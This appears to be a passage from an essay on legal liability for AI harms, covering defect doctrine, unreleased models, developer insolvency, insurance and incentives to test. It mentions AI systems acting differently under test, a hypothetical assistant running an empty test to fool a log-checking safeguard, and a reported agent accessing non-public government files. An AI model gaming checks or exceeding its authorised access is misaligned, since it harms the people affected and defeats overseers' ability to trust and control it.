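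A product can behave differently under test without having a goal. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and only then turned the pollution controls fully on. Volkswagen's engineers had put the software there on purpose, so the cars matched their design. An AI system could learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company that built it intending to deceive inspectors.

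People disagree about whether such a disposition is an engineering accident or something the word "defect" does not describe. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) comes close to the first view, arguing that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that tort law needs only limited refinements. Courts already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where nobody may know whether a treatment would have worked. Herbosch concedes that the distinction between design and manufacturing defects "does not map neatly onto AI", but sees a compelling case for calling inadequate training data a manufacturing defect. That would make a company strictly liable if it unknowingly trained its assistant on insecure code and the assistant then recommended violence.

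This view keeps attention on the people who chose the data and the release date, and makes it harder for a company to blame its own software. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would bar that defence.

The opposite view starts from the model's conduct. Ramakrishnan's article counts misaligned systems that evade and subvert human control among the most severe risks of advanced AI, and a porous metal part cannot do that. Herbosch cites one scholar who would give AI systems legal personhood and another who proposes a labour model of corporate liability for algorithms. An employer can be liable for what its employee does at work, and that liability does not depend on finding a defect.

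Ramakrishnan thinks many courts would hesitate to hold developers liable for their models' "torts" in this way, but draws a narrower lesson from employment. When a worker hurts someone, courts can judge the employer by its accident rates and how well it trains its workers, without explaining what went on in the worker's mind. They could judge an AI developer similarly.

Either view can make the developer pay the homeowner, but the difference between them matters more when an expert proposes a safeguard. Suppose the developer adds the program that compares the assistant's reports with its command log. An assistant that is trying to make its work look finished might run an empty test just to put an entry in the log. An expert who only ran old sessions through the program would overestimate how much harm it prevents, so the expert has to let the model work with the safeguard in place for long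 enough to find a way around it. The concept of a defect is therefore still workable for deciding who pays, but it is a poor guide to inspecting the product.

### Models that nobody sold

Section 1 of the Restatement (Third) applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute defective products. A model can do serious harm before its developer does either. Ramakrishnan describes five situations:

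| How the harm happens | Sale or distribution? |
|---|---|
| An insider steals poorly protected weights and uses the model to kill people | No |
| A foreign adversary intercepts weights on their way to a government for classified safety tests | No |
| A developer gives an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking it properly, and an insider there steals the model | No commercial one |
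| A developer uses an unreleased model as an online sales agent, and it confirms a stranger's delusions about his brother, whom the stranger then attacks | No |
| A developer lets anyone download a model, which leads a teenager to self-harm | Perhaps, if the developer had a commercial motive |

Negligence can cover all five, because the duty to take reasonable care does not depend on a sale. In 2008 Florida's highest court held that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. The second situation is plausible, since OpenAI's representatives once carried the weights of o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with an armed escort.

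The sale requirement excludes cases like the June 2026 breach of an Australian government website. An OpenAI agent researching public healthcare costs reached parts of a Medicare statistics portal that the government says were not public, according to *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, by the government's account, the agent opened both public and non-public files.

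OpenAI had not released the agent. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the access happened during "internal training and evaluation". Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. Even if a court found the agent's behaviour defective, there was no sale or distribution to support an American product claim. Australian law is similarly limited to goods that a manufacturer has supplied.

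A negligence claim would avoid that obstacle but face another, because the government's loss was probably purely financial, consisting of the cost of investigating and securing the site. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both agreed there was no evidence that it accessed personal records. To cover the financial loss, Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care would have to draw on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American statute against unauthorised access to computers.

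Judges could instead interpret distribution more broadly. California extended strict liability from sales to leases in 1970. But Ramakrishnan points out that such extensions have all involved companies with a commercial motive. If sharing a model for free counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a small free app on it could be liable for the model's defects too. The European Directive may cover more than American law, because it also applies to products that a company has "put into service". A court would have to decide whether running a model during training counts as putting it into service. If it doesn't, product liability begins only after training, the stage at which a model may have the fewest safeguards.

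### More harm than the developer can pay for

A shared failure can injure many people at once, and they then compete for whatever the developer owns. Ramakrishnan's example of three safety regimes showed that a developer that cannot pay in full has too little reason to make a disaster less likely, especially under strict liability. It may also have no reason to make a disaster smaller. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model cautiously or in a more profitable way. Each release has a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion under the cautious release and $5 trillion under the other. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to choose the cautious release.

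After a disaster, a company that expects a court judgment to bankrupt it may also take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since another disaster would cost it little more. This can happen under negligence too, though less often, because the company has some chance of winning and knows that more recklessness could turn the jury against it.

Character.AI's maker is a much smaller example of a company short of money after claims over its chatbots. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application that lists high costs, possible litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators as causes. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes a wave of claims before the filing. CBS News' *Character.ai files for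 bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the chief executive as citing "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

The lawsuits were not the only cause, and it is unclear how much they contributed. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million, which the company attributed to high development costs. If creditors were owed $50 million and shared only Disney's $20 million in proportion to their claims, they would receive 40 cents on the dollar, before legal fees and any priority for secured lenders. Disney's offer was the opening bid in a planned auction, so creditors would receive more if someone outbid it. Garcia and other families had agreed to settle nine months before the filing. A family whose claim was still open in October would have had to seek payment alongside the other creditors.

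Product liability can help such a family in a way that negligence does not, because every commercial seller in the chain of distribution can be strictly liable for a defective product. If the maker is insolvent, the victim may still be able to recover from another company in the chain. California courts adopted this rule partly because a seller may be the only company the victim can reach. Garcia sued Google, which could certainly pay, as a component maker. In a negligence suit, she would have had to prove that Google itself was careless.

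### Insurance

Insurance could also help pay victims. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated. Ordinary policies already cover some AI losses without mentioning them, and they expect specialised policies to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* is more pessimistic about catastrophes, because insurers set prices from past losses and extreme AI disasters have no such record. Losses from one disaster could also exceed any single insurer's capital.

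Both can be right, because the price of insurance depends on how failures cluster. Suppose each agent's failure costs $100,000 in the fleet of 10,000 agents that all fail together on one day in 100,000. That day costs $1 billion and comes about once in 270 years, so the average loss, leaving out ordinary failures, is about $3.7 million a year. An insurer that kept $1 billion in reserve for that day, at a capital cost of 10 per cent a year, would have to charge over $100 million a year, about 28 times the average loss.

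Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, lower insurance prices by using the same capital to cover unrelated disasters. Covering several AI developers would spread the risk less well, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal compensation scheme for some AI injuries, modelled on workers' compensation. The scheme would exclude financial advice, because market losses hit everyone at once and are "uninsurable". If insurers withdraw from AI, the public may lose an incentive for safer practices as well as compensation. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers can encourage companies to adopt such practices by offering lower premiums.

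Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to strict liability for commercial AI companies, which would make them pay for injuries without proof of carelessness or a defect. Many victims already have health insurance, and they would pay for a second layer of cover through higher prices. Suppose AI injuries cost the average customer $100 a year, of which a health insurer already pays $60. If the developer must insure the full $100, and liability insurers charge $1.40 for every dollar they pay out, the product's price rises by $140, of which $84 buys cover the customer already had. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability harms the people it is meant to protect unless the extra safety is worth more than the extra insurance costs.

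The duplication would be smaller where health insurers can recover their costs from a liability payment, as many can. Still, the argument is a reason to keep some requirement of fault or defect, even if both are hard to prove.

### Liability and the incentive to test

Testing a model may give victims evidence that it caused their injuries. It may also show that the developer knew of the danger, which can bring punitive damages. AI developers therefore have a reason not to test thoroughly. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same reason, but regulators can require them to report what they know. Ramakrishnan notes that AI developers face no comparable requirement.

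A hypothetical example shows how the effect differs between the two rules. Suppose an untested model would cause $100 million of harm, and testing would let the developer prevent a share e of it. Victims could prove causation 40 per cent of the time without the developer's test records and 80 per cent of the time with them. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $40 million if it does not test and $80(1 − e) million if it does, so testing lowers its expected payments only if it prevents more than half of the harm.

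Under negligence, the jury also considers how careful the developer was. Suppose a jury would find the developer careless 90 per cent of the time if it had not tested, and 40 per cent of the time if it had. The expected payment is then $36 million without testing and $32(1 − e) million with testing, so testing lowers the expected payment even if it prevents nothing.

The advantage disappears for a developer that finds a serious fault and releases the model anyway. Its records now prove carelessness as well as causation, so its expected payment under negligence rises from $36 million to about $80 million. Under strict liability it rises from $40 million to $80 million. Ramakrishnan likewise concludes that each rule discourages investigation more than the other in one respect.

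Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent evaluators to look for such risks. They could also make the directors and officers of a company that had hired no evaluators personally liable for compensation after a catastrophe, which would matter most if the company were bankrupt. In the invented example, doubling the damages for an untested model would raise the strict liability bill from $40 million to $80 million, so testing would never increase the bill.

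These penalties come with no duty to keep records, so a developer could run the tests and delete the results. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would require developers to keep the results for six years. Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to avoid bad news, although they depend on the developer for access to its models.

*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an approach in which developers receive immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. Developers would no longer fear creating evidence that could be used against them, but an injured person would have no claim.

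Penalties that depend on a successful lawsuit also miss incidents that nobody can sue over. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI discovered the June breaches in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address. Nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused the delay. But with no sale and no obvious injury, the threat of extra damages would have given OpenAI little reason to report sooner. Ramakrishnan wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce such risks before they cause harm, and to give independent parties the power to check that they do.
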